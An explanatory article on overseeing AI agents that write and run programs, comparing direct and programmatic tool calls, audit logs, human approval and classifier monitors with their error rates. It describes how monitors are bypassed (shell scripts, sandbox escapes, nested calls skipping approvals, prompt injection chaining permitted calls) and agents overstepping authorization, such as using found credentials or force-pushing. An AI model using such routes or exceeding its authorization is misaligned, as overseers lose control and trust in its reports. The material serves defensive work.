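# Monitoring AI agents that act by writing and running programs

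## From single tool calls to programs

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by reading a file, searching the web or changing a record in a company's database. Operators usually want these actions checked, since models make mistakes and sometimes do things their operators never wanted. The simplest agents take one action at a time, so each check covers something small and definite. Since late 2025, AI companies have also promoted agents in which the model writes a short program that takes the actions, sometimes hundreds of them, before the model receives any new input. Checks designed for single actions must then be applied to programs, and researchers have only partly measured how well this works.

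### One round of the loop

A language model produces text, so it cannot open a database by itself. The *harness*, the ordinary software around the model, passes it inputs, carries out its actions and returns the results. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists tools, memory, permission boundaries and sandboxes (closed-off environments for running code) among the harness's parts.

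A *direct tool call* is one named action with its arguments, which the model issues and the harness carries out before the model continues. *Programmatic tool calling*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that must find out which of 20 employees have gone over their expense budgets. The harness sends the model the request and a description of a tool that looks up one employee's expenses. The model replies with a short structured message that names the tool and the employee. *Code Mode* (2025), by Varda and Pai of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, explains that the model is trained to put special markers before and after such a message. When the closing marker appears, the harness pauses the model, reads the message, runs the tool and feeds the result back in as new input. The model reads the first employee's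 expenses and writes the next call, so checking all 20 employees takes about 20 rounds.

The model never runs anything in this loop. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle in five steps and leaves execution to the developer's application. The natural place for a check is therefore after the model issues a call and before the application executes it. A model may also issue several calls in a single turn, which OpenAI allows by default, so the 20 lookups might need only a round or two. All the results still go back to the model before its next turn.

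### The same work as a program

A *generated program* is code that the agent writes and runs in order to act. For the expense job, the model would write a few lines of Python that call the lookup tool like an ordinary function for each of the 20 employees, compare the totals with the limits, and print the names of those who overspent.

In Anthropic's version, the code runs in a sandbox and pauses whenever it calls a tool. The developer's application supplies the result, and the code continues. The program receives the thousands of expense lines, and the model receives only what the program prints at the end, a few lines instead of hundreds of kilobytes. Tool calls from a running program are *nested calls*, and how they are reported to the application depends on the design.

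### Where the idea came from

In 2022 and 2023, researchers had models write code to control robots and game characters. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* that those systems typically relied on a fixed set of basic commands and had trouble adjusting to feedback from the environment. They propose CodeAct, in which the agent takes every action in its environment by writing Python. The model writes a piece of code, sees the output or error message, and writes the next piece. A single loop can apply the same sequence of tools to every input, while older formats need a separate action for each one.

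They tested this on 17 models in two experiments. The first used tasks that need only one call, so loops and variables could not help. For most models, code still did about as well as the alternatives or better. The second used 82 tasks that typically need several calls to several tools. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of these with code and 53.7% with the next best format, and code took about two fewer turns on average. Wang and colleagues report that code needed up to 30% fewer actions. Most of the open models of the time could barely do these tasks in any format, so the evidence for a benefit comes mainly from the stronger models.

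This became a product because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. Developers also pay by the token, a word or piece of a word. In November 2024 Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside systems, and within a year developers were routinely building agents with hundreds or thousands of tools. Varda and Pai published Code Mode in September 2025 to handle this many tools. It converts them into a programming interface and gives the model just one tool, which runs code. They suggest that this works because models have trained on real code from millions of open-source projects, but on only a few contrived examples of tool calls.

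In a November 2025 post on code execution with MCP, Anthropic argued that having agents call tools through code reduces token costs. Tool descriptions can fill the context window before the model reads the request, and tool results add more tokens. If an agent fetches the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting and attaches it to a customer record, the whole transcript passes through the model twice, which could add 50,000 tokens. In Anthropic's example, token use falls from 150,000 to 2,000 when the agent opens tool descriptions only as it needs them and moves the data in code. The example is hypothetical, and measured savings are much smaller.

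In the same post, Anthropic presents keeping intermediate results out of the model's view by default as a privacy benefit. This is also a drawback for oversight, because a model cannot notice anything odd in data it never reads. Anthropic also concedes that running agent-written code requires sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring that direct tool calls do not need.

Companies adopted this approach quickly. By February 2026, Cloudflare was offering its entire interface, more than 2,500 operations, through two tools that run code. Carey's *Code Mode* (2026) puts their descriptions at about 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.17 million for an equivalent set of ordinary tools. OpenAI added its own version with the GPT-5.6 model series, released on 9 July 2026 according to *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a notice on its developer forum. Anthropic has made calling from code the default in current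 versions of Claude's web search tool, so developers who want direct calls have to request them.

### What it saves

The savings depend heavily on the kind of work. In Anthropic's internal evaluations, programs cut billed input tokens by roughly 38% on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, without changing accuracy. For live requests that list 10 to 49 tools, the company reports typical savings of 20 to 40%. On τ²-bench, which sets agents tasks in airline, retail and telecom settings, programs cost about 8% more and scores stayed the same. Each turn in that benchmark involves only one or two calls in sequence, so programs save too little to offset the overhead of starting the sandbox and writing the script.

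Anthropic's guide also cites an 11% improvement with 24% fewer input tokens on two web search benchmarks. These figures come from Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The 11% is an average gain in percentage points. Opus rose from 45.3% to 61.6% on BrowseComp, where the agent must find one obscure fact, and gained 7.5 points on DeepSearchQA, where it must find many correct answers. When Anthropic weighted tokens by price, the total fell for Sonnet but rose for Opus, so using fewer input tokens did not always lower the cost.

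Outside the AI labs, *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared programs with direct tool calls on 14 models, using 309 tasks from a standard tool-calling benchmark. Programs matched or beat direct calls for 11 of the models. The other three, all older OpenAI models, scored roughly 20 to 27 percentage points lower with programs because they wrote line breaks incorrectly, which crashed their scripts. In tests with many independent calls, programs used more tokens than direct calls below about 26 calls and fewer above that. Claude Sonnet 5 could issue 70 direct calls in one turn without dropping any, but at 100 it never issued the full set, while its programs made all 100.

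The tools in this comparison were stand-ins that returned whatever arguments they received, so Patel and colleagues measured whether models write the right calls. Their results don't show whether a program can handle unexpected output from a real tool, which is a source of much of the danger.

Programs also don't reliably produce better work. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, an Apple benchmark for tasks that involve images, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success rate was 7.7 points higher with code than with structured calls, GPT-5.4's hardly differed, and Kimi 2.6 did better with structured calls. They describe structured calls as auditable but cumbersome for complicated sequences. The case for programs looks strongest for long, repetitive jobs, mostly because of cost and speed.

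### Closing inactive accounts

In an invented example of such a job, a company asks an agent to close every customer account with no login for a year, and gives it a list of 200 accounts. The agent can call `get_account`, which returns an account's record, and `close_account`, which closes the account. Of the 200 accounts, 12 are inactive, with a last login more than a year ago. Another 30 have no login date because an old database migration lost it. Their records don't show whether the customers have logged in in the past year, so the instruction doesn't justify closing those accounts.

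The agent writes this program:

```python
import time

YEAR = 365 * 24 * 60 * 60
cutoff = time.time() - YEAR
closed = 0

for account_id in account_ids:                # 200 accounts
    account = get_account(account_id)
    last_login = account["last_login"] or 0   # seconds since 1 January 1970
    if last_login < cutoff:
        close_account(account_id)
        closed += 1

print(f"Closed {closed} inactive accounts.")
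```

Computers often store a date as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. When the login date is missing, `or 0` substitutes zero, a common way to keep a script from crashing on an empty field. But zero is also a valid date, 1 January 1970, which is more than a year ago, so the program closes the 30 accounts with no date along with the 12 inactive ones.

The program makes 242 calls, 200 to `get_account` and 42 to `close_account`, but the model has taken only one action. The only output the model receives afterwards is a line reporting that the program closed 42 inactive accounts. The line looks normal, though 30 of the 42 closures were unjustified.

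The program handled all 30 incomplete records with a line that the model wrote before it had seen any records. With direct calls, the model would have seen each record before closing that account. If the 30 incomplete records were scattered at random through the list, the first would turn up on average at about the sixth or seventh lookup (201/31 ≈ 6.5). The model might then stop and ask what the blank date means, but it might also treat the missing date as a very old one, as the program did. Fetching many records in one turn would still give the model a chance to notice the blanks, because it must read the dates before it can choose which accounts to close.

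OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* advises developers to use direct calls when each result needs fresh judgment and, by default, for writes (actions that change something). Under that advice, the program would do the 200 lookups and the model would issue the closures itself. The model would probably notice the error if the program printed the records with their blank dates, but would not if it printed only the 42 account numbers.

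### Monitors, logs and error rates

There are other possible safeguards besides the model. An *action monitor* is a person, rule or model that judges an agent's actions and can flag or block them. For the account job, the monitor could be an employee who approves each closure, or a rule that no account may close without a login date on file. An *audit log* is a lasting record of the agent's actions, kept where the agent cannot alter it. A log prevents nothing by itself, but the company could use it to find the 30 customers afterwards and restore their accounts.

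A monitor's *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its *false-negative rate* is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Both depend on what counts as an action. A monitor that blocks every call to `close_account` stops all 30 bad closures, so its false-negative rate is zero, but it also stops the 12 proper ones. Its false-positive rate is 100% among harmless closures, so the agent cannot do its job, but only 5.7% among all 212 harmless calls (200 lookups and 12 closures).

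A monitor that rules on the program as a whole treats it as a single action, so it can only pass or block all the closures together, both the 12 proper ones and the 30 bad ones. Error rates from tests on single calls are therefore a poor guide to how the same monitor would perform on programs.

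## What the harness can still see inside a program

A monitor has to judge a program as a single action only if it doesn't receive the program's separate calls. Whether it receives them depends on how the program can access the outside world. A *mediated program* can affect the outside world only through tools that the harness serves, so each change it makes begins as a nested call to the harness. An *unmediated program* has ordinary access to a shell, files or the network, and can change things without going through the harness. The account-closing program could run either way with nearly the same code.

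Mediation gives a monitor the *resolved arguments* of each call, the actual values passed in it. The program's text contains `close_account(account_id)`, which doesn't identify a customer. The program determines which accounts to close only when it runs, by comparing each login date with the cutoff. A harness that receives the nested call gets the account number with it.

### How OpenAI reports nested calls

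OpenAI has the model write JavaScript and runs each program in a fresh, isolated copy of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The program has no direct network access and no general file system. It can't install packages or start other processes, and its variables disappear when it ends. It can reach other systems only through the tools the developer has enabled for that request, which makes it a mediated program.

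OpenAI's example is a stock check for one product. The application offers two functions, one for available units and one for requested units, and marks both as callable from a program. The model writes a script that calls both at once and works out the shortage. OpenAI starts the script, which pauses when it reaches the two calls. The response to the application then contains these separate items:

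- A `program` item holds the full text of the script and an identifier, `call_prog_123`.
- Two `function_call` items each hold a function's name, its resolved arguments (here the product code `sku_123`) and an identifier of their own. Each also has a `caller` field containing `call_prog_123`, which links the call to the program that made it.

The application runs the two functions and returns the results, 42 units available and 31 requested. It also returns the `caller` field unchanged, which OpenAI uses to resume the right program. When the script finishes, a `program_output` item contains the final result, a shortage of zero, along with the program's identifier and a status of completed or incomplete. A longer script can pause many times before it finishes.

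OpenAI runs the JavaScript, but the application still runs its own functions when the program calls them. The developer can therefore check each call between receiving it and executing it, as with direct tool calls. OpenAI tells developers to check each call's arguments and permissions at that point, even when the call comes from a program that OpenAI hosts.

In this example, the script's text arrives in the same response as its first calls, so an application could read the whole program before answering any of them. If the program uses only the application's own functions, nothing outside the program has changed by then. Tools that OpenAI runs itself, such as its hosted shell, may already have changed something, because the application doesn't execute those calls.

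### How Anthropic reports them

Anthropic has the model write Python, which runs in a Linux container. Each time the code pauses for a tool call, the application receives a `tool_use` block in the same format as a direct call. The `caller` field distinguishes the two. For a direct call it contains only the type `direct`, and for a call from code it names the code execution tool and gives the identifier of the run that made it. The application sends back the result with the container's identifier.

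With small changes of syntax, the account program could run this way. One of its 42 closures might reach the company's application as follows:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_0157",
  "name": "close_account",
  "input": {"account_id": "A-0093"},
  "caller": {
    "type": "code_execution_20260120",
    "tool_id": "srvtoolu_0001"
  }
}
```

A moment earlier, the application had also returned the record with the missing login date, when the program looked up account A-0093. The application has access to intermediate results even when they stay out of the model's context, because it supplies them.

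Anthropic's container lets a program do more than OpenAI's runtime does. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the container includes a file system and Bash, the standard Linux command shell, but has no internet access. A program can therefore do a good deal inside the container that doesn't appear in any tool call. Files stay there unless a command saves them to a designated output folder, and a later program can use them if the application reuses the container. The program still needs a tool to affect anything outside the container.

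Both companies let developers use the `allowed_callers` setting to mark a tool as callable directly, from code, or both. Anthropic describes the setting as guidance to Claude, so an application that depends on it should also check the `caller` field and refuse calls that the setting doesn't allow. Anthropic's strict mode makes arguments match a tool's declared format, but Anthropic doesn't support it for tools called from code, so the application has to validate those arguments itself.

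### The same script in a shell

A shell command leaves a much less detailed record. OpenAI's *Shell* describes two linked items: a `shell_call` with the commands the model requested, and a `shell_call_output` with what they printed and how they ended. The format is the same whether the command lists a folder or starts a script that makes hundreds of changes.

Suppose the company gives its agent a shell on a machine that holds credentials for the account service. The agent saves the program as `close_inactive.py`, with versions of `get_account` and `close_account` that contact the service over the network. It then runs `python close_inactive.py`. The service receives the same 242 requests as before, but the harness handles one command.

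| What the harness has | Mediated program | Script in a shell |
|---|---|---|
| Program text | Recorded with the code run | Recorded only if the agent wrote the file through the harness |
| Calls to the account service | 242 records, each linked to the program | One command, with its output |
| Accounts closed | 42 account numbers | The total, 42 |
| Missing login dates | Blank in 30 lookup results | Nothing |
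| Text returned to the model | One line | The same line |

The model lacks the same information in both runs, so they differ only in what the company can check. In the mediated run, the company's application could enforce the rule that no account may close without a login date on file. It would refuse 30 closures and allow 12, as it would if the model had made the calls directly. In the shell run, the harness has nowhere to apply that rule, so the company would have to build it into the account service or find another way to observe the script.

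Ordinary telemetry doesn't show everything a script changes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can export an event each time a tool finishes, recording whether the tool succeeded, how long it took, and the sizes of its input and result. For a Bash command, the event includes the command's text only if the operator turns on a setting for tool details. That setting also makes the event identify any commit (a saved set of code changes) made by a successful `git commit` command. Claude Code can report the commit because its developers wrote code to recognize it, but they can't write such code for every change a script might make.

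Network restrictions put a shell somewhere between the two cases. OpenAI's hosted shell has no outbound access by default, but a developer can open it to named domains. A list of domains can allow or block the script's access to the account service, but it can't allow lookups while refusing closures. Varda and Pai make a related argument for giving programs a set of named functions. They argue that a supervisor who filters network traffic may struggle to tell which requests a task needs, while functions make the boundary explicit.

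### Products called "code mode"

Several products now call this way of working "code mode", but readers can't tell from the name how much the harness controls. In Varda and Pai's original design, the sandbox has no internet access, and each call goes back to the agent's own software, which holds the access keys and forwards the call to the right tool. The current version, described in Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works*, intercepts every call before it runs and can log it or hold it for approval. It also blocks direct network requests unless the developer configures a route for them.

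The Python library mcp-use, which connects agents to MCP tools, offers much weaker protection. Its documentation warns that code mode runs the agent's code inside the application's own process, with the application's permissions. The library omits `import`, `open` and `eval` from the built-in functions it gives the code, but the code can still reach them through other objects and so gain access to the operating system, files and credentials. The documentation advises developers to put the whole client in a container or virtual machine if untrusted input could influence the code.

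The account program might look fully mediated under mcp-use, because it would make its 242 calls through the library. But another program could make the same calls and also send the customer records to an outside server. A list of nested calls is complete only if the program had no other way to reach outside systems, which can't be determined from the list alone.

OpenClaw's *Code Mode internals* describes an agent system in which every nested call goes through the same approval policy and audit events as other tool calls. By default, however, the code runs in a component of Node, a common JavaScript runtime, that OpenClaw says is not a security boundary. Code that escapes this component can act without making a nested call, and so avoid these checks. Developers who need isolation can switch to the QuickJS engine.

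Docker's agent has the opposite weakness. As Docker's *Code Mode* explains, its scripts run in a sandboxed engine and can reach the outside only through the agent's tools. The software could therefore check each call, but Docker applies permissions and approval prompts only to calls that the model makes. In code mode the model makes just one, to the tool that runs scripts, and calls from inside the script skip those checks. If the company had a rule denying `close_account`, a script that a person had approved could still call it without that person being asked about the call.

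Even a sealed sandbox with a check on every call controls little if the tools are too broad. OpenAI lets programs call local and hosted shells. If the account program used a shell to run `close_inactive.py`, the harness would record the nested shell command but not what the script did. OpenClaw warns that granting a powerful tool gives its capabilities to the sandboxed code.

Microsoft's *Hyperlight CodeAct*, a guide to one of these sandboxes, explains that the sandbox can't fix this because the tools run outside it, in the host process. They have that process's files, network access and credentials, and the sandbox's limits on files and network don't apply to them. Microsoft recommends narrow tools for sensitive resources. With a broad tool, such as one that accepts any SQL command, a single command could close all 42 accounts, and the harness would receive the condition for closing them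 but not the account numbers.

### What changes even when every call is visible

Full mediation with narrow tools still differs from direct tool calling, as Dunkel (2026) explains from having built such a system. *DADL* presents his format for describing web services so that agents can call them. His public registry describes 1,833 tools, but the model receives only two, one to search the catalog and one to execute a JavaScript snippet. This reduces the tokens needed to present the tools to the model from about 142,000 to about 1,000, and he sets out what an organization gives up in return.

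With ordinary tools, any software between the model and the tool receives a named call in a fixed format, which it can inspect and approve without running anything. In code mode, the same software receives a snippet of code. Dunkel notes that it can still inspect the snippet before the run, but this now means analyzing code instead of comparing a call with its declared format. Approval screens and logging tools need new versions that show the calls inside the snippet. A screen that the company had set to ask before every `close_account` would receive only requests for `execute`. Dunkel's system could offer the tools individually again, but that would bring back the extra token use it was built to avoid.

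His own system does check each nested call, by comparing the user's role with a label on the tool, such as "read" or "dangerous", before sending the request. That would stop an agent from closing accounts for someone who has no right to close them. It wouldn't distinguish the 12 proper closures from the 30 bad ones, because all 42 use the same tool under the same label.

The *unit of approval* also grows. Microsoft's *CodeAct* explains that in Microsoft's agent framework, one approval covers the entire code run. For the account program, a person would have to decide before the first lookup, without knowing how many accounts will close or which ones. Some products can instead pause mid-run for approval of a particular call. The person then knows the account number, but earlier closures have already taken effect.

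The order of the calls affects how much a reviewer can learn before an action takes effect. The account program looks up one account at a time and perhaps closes it before looking up the next. When the application receives the first closure, it can't determine whether 1 or 199 more will follow. If the program finished all its lookups and then issued the closures together, as OpenAI's stock example does with its two calls, a monitor could examine the full list of 42 before any account closed. Developers can ask for programs in that form without using more of the model's context.

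No model evaluates what happens between calls. The application may receive 30 records with blank dates, but it will act on them only if someone has written a rule or attached a monitor to handle them. It also can't easily alert the agent to them, because while nested calls are waiting for results, Anthropic accepts only tool results from the application and rejects any accompanying text. If the application refuses a call, the refusal therefore goes to the running code, which may not pass it on to the agent.

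The account program ignores whatever `close_account` returns and adds one to its count. If the application refused a call by returning an ordinary value, the program would carry on and report 42 closures when only 12 had happened. If the application raised an error instead, the program would stop at the first account without a date and leave the rest of the list unprocessed. So a monitor can block the right calls and still leave the model with a false report or a half-finished job. After the program ends, the operator needs to tell the model separately what the monitor blocked.

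Dunkel also points out that *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions for the model in data it reads, changes when the agent writes code. Instead of trying to get the agent to call a known tool, as with an ordinary agent, the attacker can try to get it to make a whole sequence of calls in an order nobody anticipated. Permission checks still apply to each call, but every call in a harmful sequence may be permitted. For example, a program that looked up customer records and then posted them to a public page might need only read and write permissions that the agent has for good reasons.

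### Whether code is easier to audit

People who build these systems disagree about whether programs make agents easier or harder to audit. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say that code execution makes tool use "more explicit and auditable". They want agents to write in a language whose compiler rejects unsafe programs before they run. A written program is clearly better for that purpose than a series of separate calls. But the remark about auditing is background in their introduction, and their experiments test whether agents can write such code and whether the compiler stops leaks and harmful side effects.

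OpenAI's default of using direct calls for writes also applies to actions that need approval, and its stated purpose is "to preserve a clear authorization boundary". A person who approves a direct call to close account A-0093 has authorized that closure, but if they approve a program, it is less clear which closures they agreed to. OpenAI's interface reports each nested call to the application's functions, so the default can't be meant to make up for hidden calls. OpenAI also tells developers to require approval in the application for high-impact actions, whether the call is direct or comes from a program.

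In one guide, Microsoft says that code keeps the agent's plan "compact and auditable in one code block", but recommends direct tool calls where each side effect should stay individually visible to the model and the user. These statements are compatible because a plan can be easy to audit even when its side effects are not individually visible.

In the account example, the plan is easier to review in code than in a series of direct closures. The program states the rule for closing accounts in a few lines, including the mistake, `or 0`. A reviewer who knows what that does can question it before any account is closed. If the model made 42 direct closures, the rule might not be written down anywhere, and the reviewer would have to work it out from the model's explanation or the pattern of closures. But the program's text doesn't show that 30 records lack a date, so a reviewer could reasonably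 take `or 0` for a precaution against a rare case.

Splitting the job as OpenAI advises, with a program doing the lookups and direct calls closing the accounts, would keep much of both benefits. The program would have to return each candidate's last login, following OpenAI's instruction to include the evidence behind a result. The split uses more tokens and requires up to 42 approvals, which is reasonable for closing customer accounts but probably excessive for changes that are easy to reverse.

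The argument that code is easier to audit than direct calls is also much stronger when the program is mediated. An auditor then has the rule in the program's text and its consequences in the 242 linked records, which is more than direct calls would provide. For the script run in a shell, the auditor has the command, the line the script printed, and perhaps the script's text if the harness recorded the agent writing it.

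## Review before the program runs, by people and by models

Coding agents already stop at points where a reviewer could question the `or 0` in the account program before any account closes. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's manual mode asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The user would see the program's text when the agent saved it as `close_inactive.py`, then get a second prompt before the agent ran `python close_inactive.py`. In a mode that accepts file edits automatically, the user would get only the second prompt, for a command that contains none of the program's code.

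### How people answer approval prompts

Users accepted 93% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading. Anthropic suspects that many have, and calls the problem *approval fatigue*, in which people who click through many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

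Claude can present a plan for approval before it starts a task. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The gap probably overstates the difference in vigilance, because people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another design. But it suggests that they read plans and form opinions about them.

The account program contains a plan, but the user sees it as a permission request. The agent could instead write that it would close every account with no login for a year and would treat a missing login date as a very old one. An employee who had skimmed past `or 0` in the code might well object to that.

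Many users also turn off some permission prompts in advance. In Claude Code they can write *allow-rules*, patterns for commands that may run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule for Bash, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allows every command that starts Python. Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule practically equivalent, since Python will run whatever program the agent writes. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

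Allow-rules are much riskier for programs than for narrow tools. A rule that always allows `get_account` permits only lookups, while one that always allows `python` lets the agent run any program it writes on that machine without a prompt, including the account program.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal users of Codex, the company's coding agent, allowed all commands beginning with `python` to run outside its sandbox. One user had given standing permission for a command that starts another Codex agent with approvals and the sandbox turned off.

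OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends precise rules such as `cargo test`, which runs the tests of a project written in Rust. That is better than allowing `python`, but coding agents often write tests, so the rule still lets the agent run any code that it can put in a test file.

### A test of people against a classifier

Anthropic compared human reviewers with *auto mode*, a Claude Code setting in which a second model, the classifier, decides whether an action may run. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

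Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused to approve the dangerous command they were shown. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers caught just six that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped only 943. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

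These results probably exaggerate how careless people are, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command. Anthropic also makes the product that won the comparison. It reports no false-positive rate for the classifier on the study's ordinary prompts, which matters because a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The most important limitation for programs is that the planted commands were clearly dangerous. `python close_inactive.py` looks routine, and the study doesn't show how often either reviewer would find a mistake inside the file.

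Letting the model issue the 42 closures directly, with an employee approving each one, would be a weaker fix for the account program because of the decline over a session. By the later prompts, the employee would be close to the point where the testers caught one dangerous command in 20. A single screen listing the 42 accounts with their last logins would probably work better, since the employee would make one decision and see the 30 blank dates together.

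Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment's result but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode. Some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise the rate of harm in those sessions even if manual review was as good as auto mode's.

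### How auto mode reviews a program

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. In August 2026 the company made it the default on several subscription plans. According to Anthropic, current versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode by default.

Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first allows tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and anything the user's remaining allow-rules cover. It then allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review those through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. For the account job, the agent could save `close_inactive.py` in the project without a review, but trying to run the file would trigger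 one.

In auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad allow-rules, including those for the whole shell and for interpreters such as Python and Node. Anthropic says that otherwise the commands most capable of causing damage would never reach the classifier, and admits that its list of such rules can't be complete. Narrow rules stay in force, but Anthropic warns that they can still let a destructive argument through, such as a script path that the rule's author didn't anticipate. Users can choose to have the classifier check nearly every shell command, which makes commands slower to start.

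Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage and so skip the slower reasoning.

Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of tools. The explanations might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results might contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on a test set of dangerous actions. When it included only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

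The classifier is instructed to judge an action by its real effect, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes code to a file and then runs the file, the classifier should evaluate the code. If a Python script assembles a shell command from pieces, the classifier should work out the assembled command and judge that. It does this by reading the conversation, unlike rule-based tools, which analyze code mechanically.

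This can work only when the pieces are in the conversation. The account program's text would be there, because the agent wrote it through a tool call. A script that was already on the machine, or that another program had generated, would appear only as a file name. Even if the agent read the file, the contents would be a tool result, which the classifier doesn't receive.

The classifier also doesn't receive values that come from running a program, and Anthropic has a rule for one dangerous case. The command `rm -rf "$VAR"` deletes a folder and everything in it, with the shell replacing `$VAR` with the folder's name. If nothing in the conversation the classifier receives sets that name, the classifier blocks the command by default. The agent can try again with the actual path written out, which the classifier can then check.

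`close_account(account_id)` has the same gap. Even if the agent called it directly, the classifier would receive 42 account numbers without the lookup results that distinguish the 12 proper closures from the 30 bad ones, so it would have no basis for blocking only the bad ones.

Anthropic has since begun to supply the classifier with selected facts. It receives the repository's current status before a Git command that could discard unsaved work, and the destination's visibility (public or private) before a push. Claude Code can look these up itself, so the classifier gets them without reading arbitrary tool output. A company could do something similar for its own tools, for example by giving the reviewer a count of the accounts with no login date.

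### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic published error rates for each stage in March 2026, on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 real tool calls | Overeager actions missed, of 52 real cases | Data theft attempts missed, of 1,000 synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 calls came from Anthropic employees' ordinary work. An action is "overeager" if the agent was trying to help with the user's task but went beyond what the user had authorized, such as by using a login credential it happened to find. The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage flagged.

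The 17% miss rate is the most relevant one for ordinary use, and also the least certain. It is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases include only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing, and those may well be harder for a classifier to catch too.

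In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. The classifier would accept the vague request as permission for the force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions to fix this, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

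A classifier could easily make this error with the account program. The user's request covers only 12 of the 42 closures, but it looks like consent to all of them because the user asked the agent to close accounts and supplied the list. To see that the request doesn't cover the other 30, the classifier would have to notice the faulty line and guess that some records have no date.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested the classifier for Anthropic by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier. Apollo then retested it on those attacks and on others that Anthropic had never received. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of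 those the old version had caught. So most of the improvement seems to be real and not just a response to known examples. But the attacks were deliberately malicious, so the result is little evidence of how well the classifier catches honest mistakes like the one in the account program.

In March Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backward for people who carefully approve every action by hand. The August study doesn't contradict this, because it measured how testers reviewed commands in practice, and most of them weren't careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which would probably include closing customers' accounts.

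### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit within certain folders and run local commands without network access. When it needs to go beyond those limits, it must ask for approval, and Auto-review sends the request to a separate Codex agent instead of a person. Actions the sandbox already permits run without review.

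Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and rejected seven. After four of the rejections Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The reviewer rejected about 1% of the requests it received but 0.07% of all actions. Either figure could be called "the rejection rate", which is one reason to be careful when comparing monitors.

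The reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI, it gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls with their outputs, and the exact request, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also make read-only checks, though it rarely does. Auto-review therefore accepts some of the risk that Anthropic avoids, because an attacker's text in a tool result can reach the reviewer. But the reviewer may also have the facts that an approval depends on.

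That could matter for the account job if the agent had first printed the 200 records, because the blank dates would be in the tool output and Auto-review might connect them with `or 0`. If the agent had gone straight to the full program, the conversation would not yet contain any records, and Auto-review would have no more information about them than Anthropic's reviewer.

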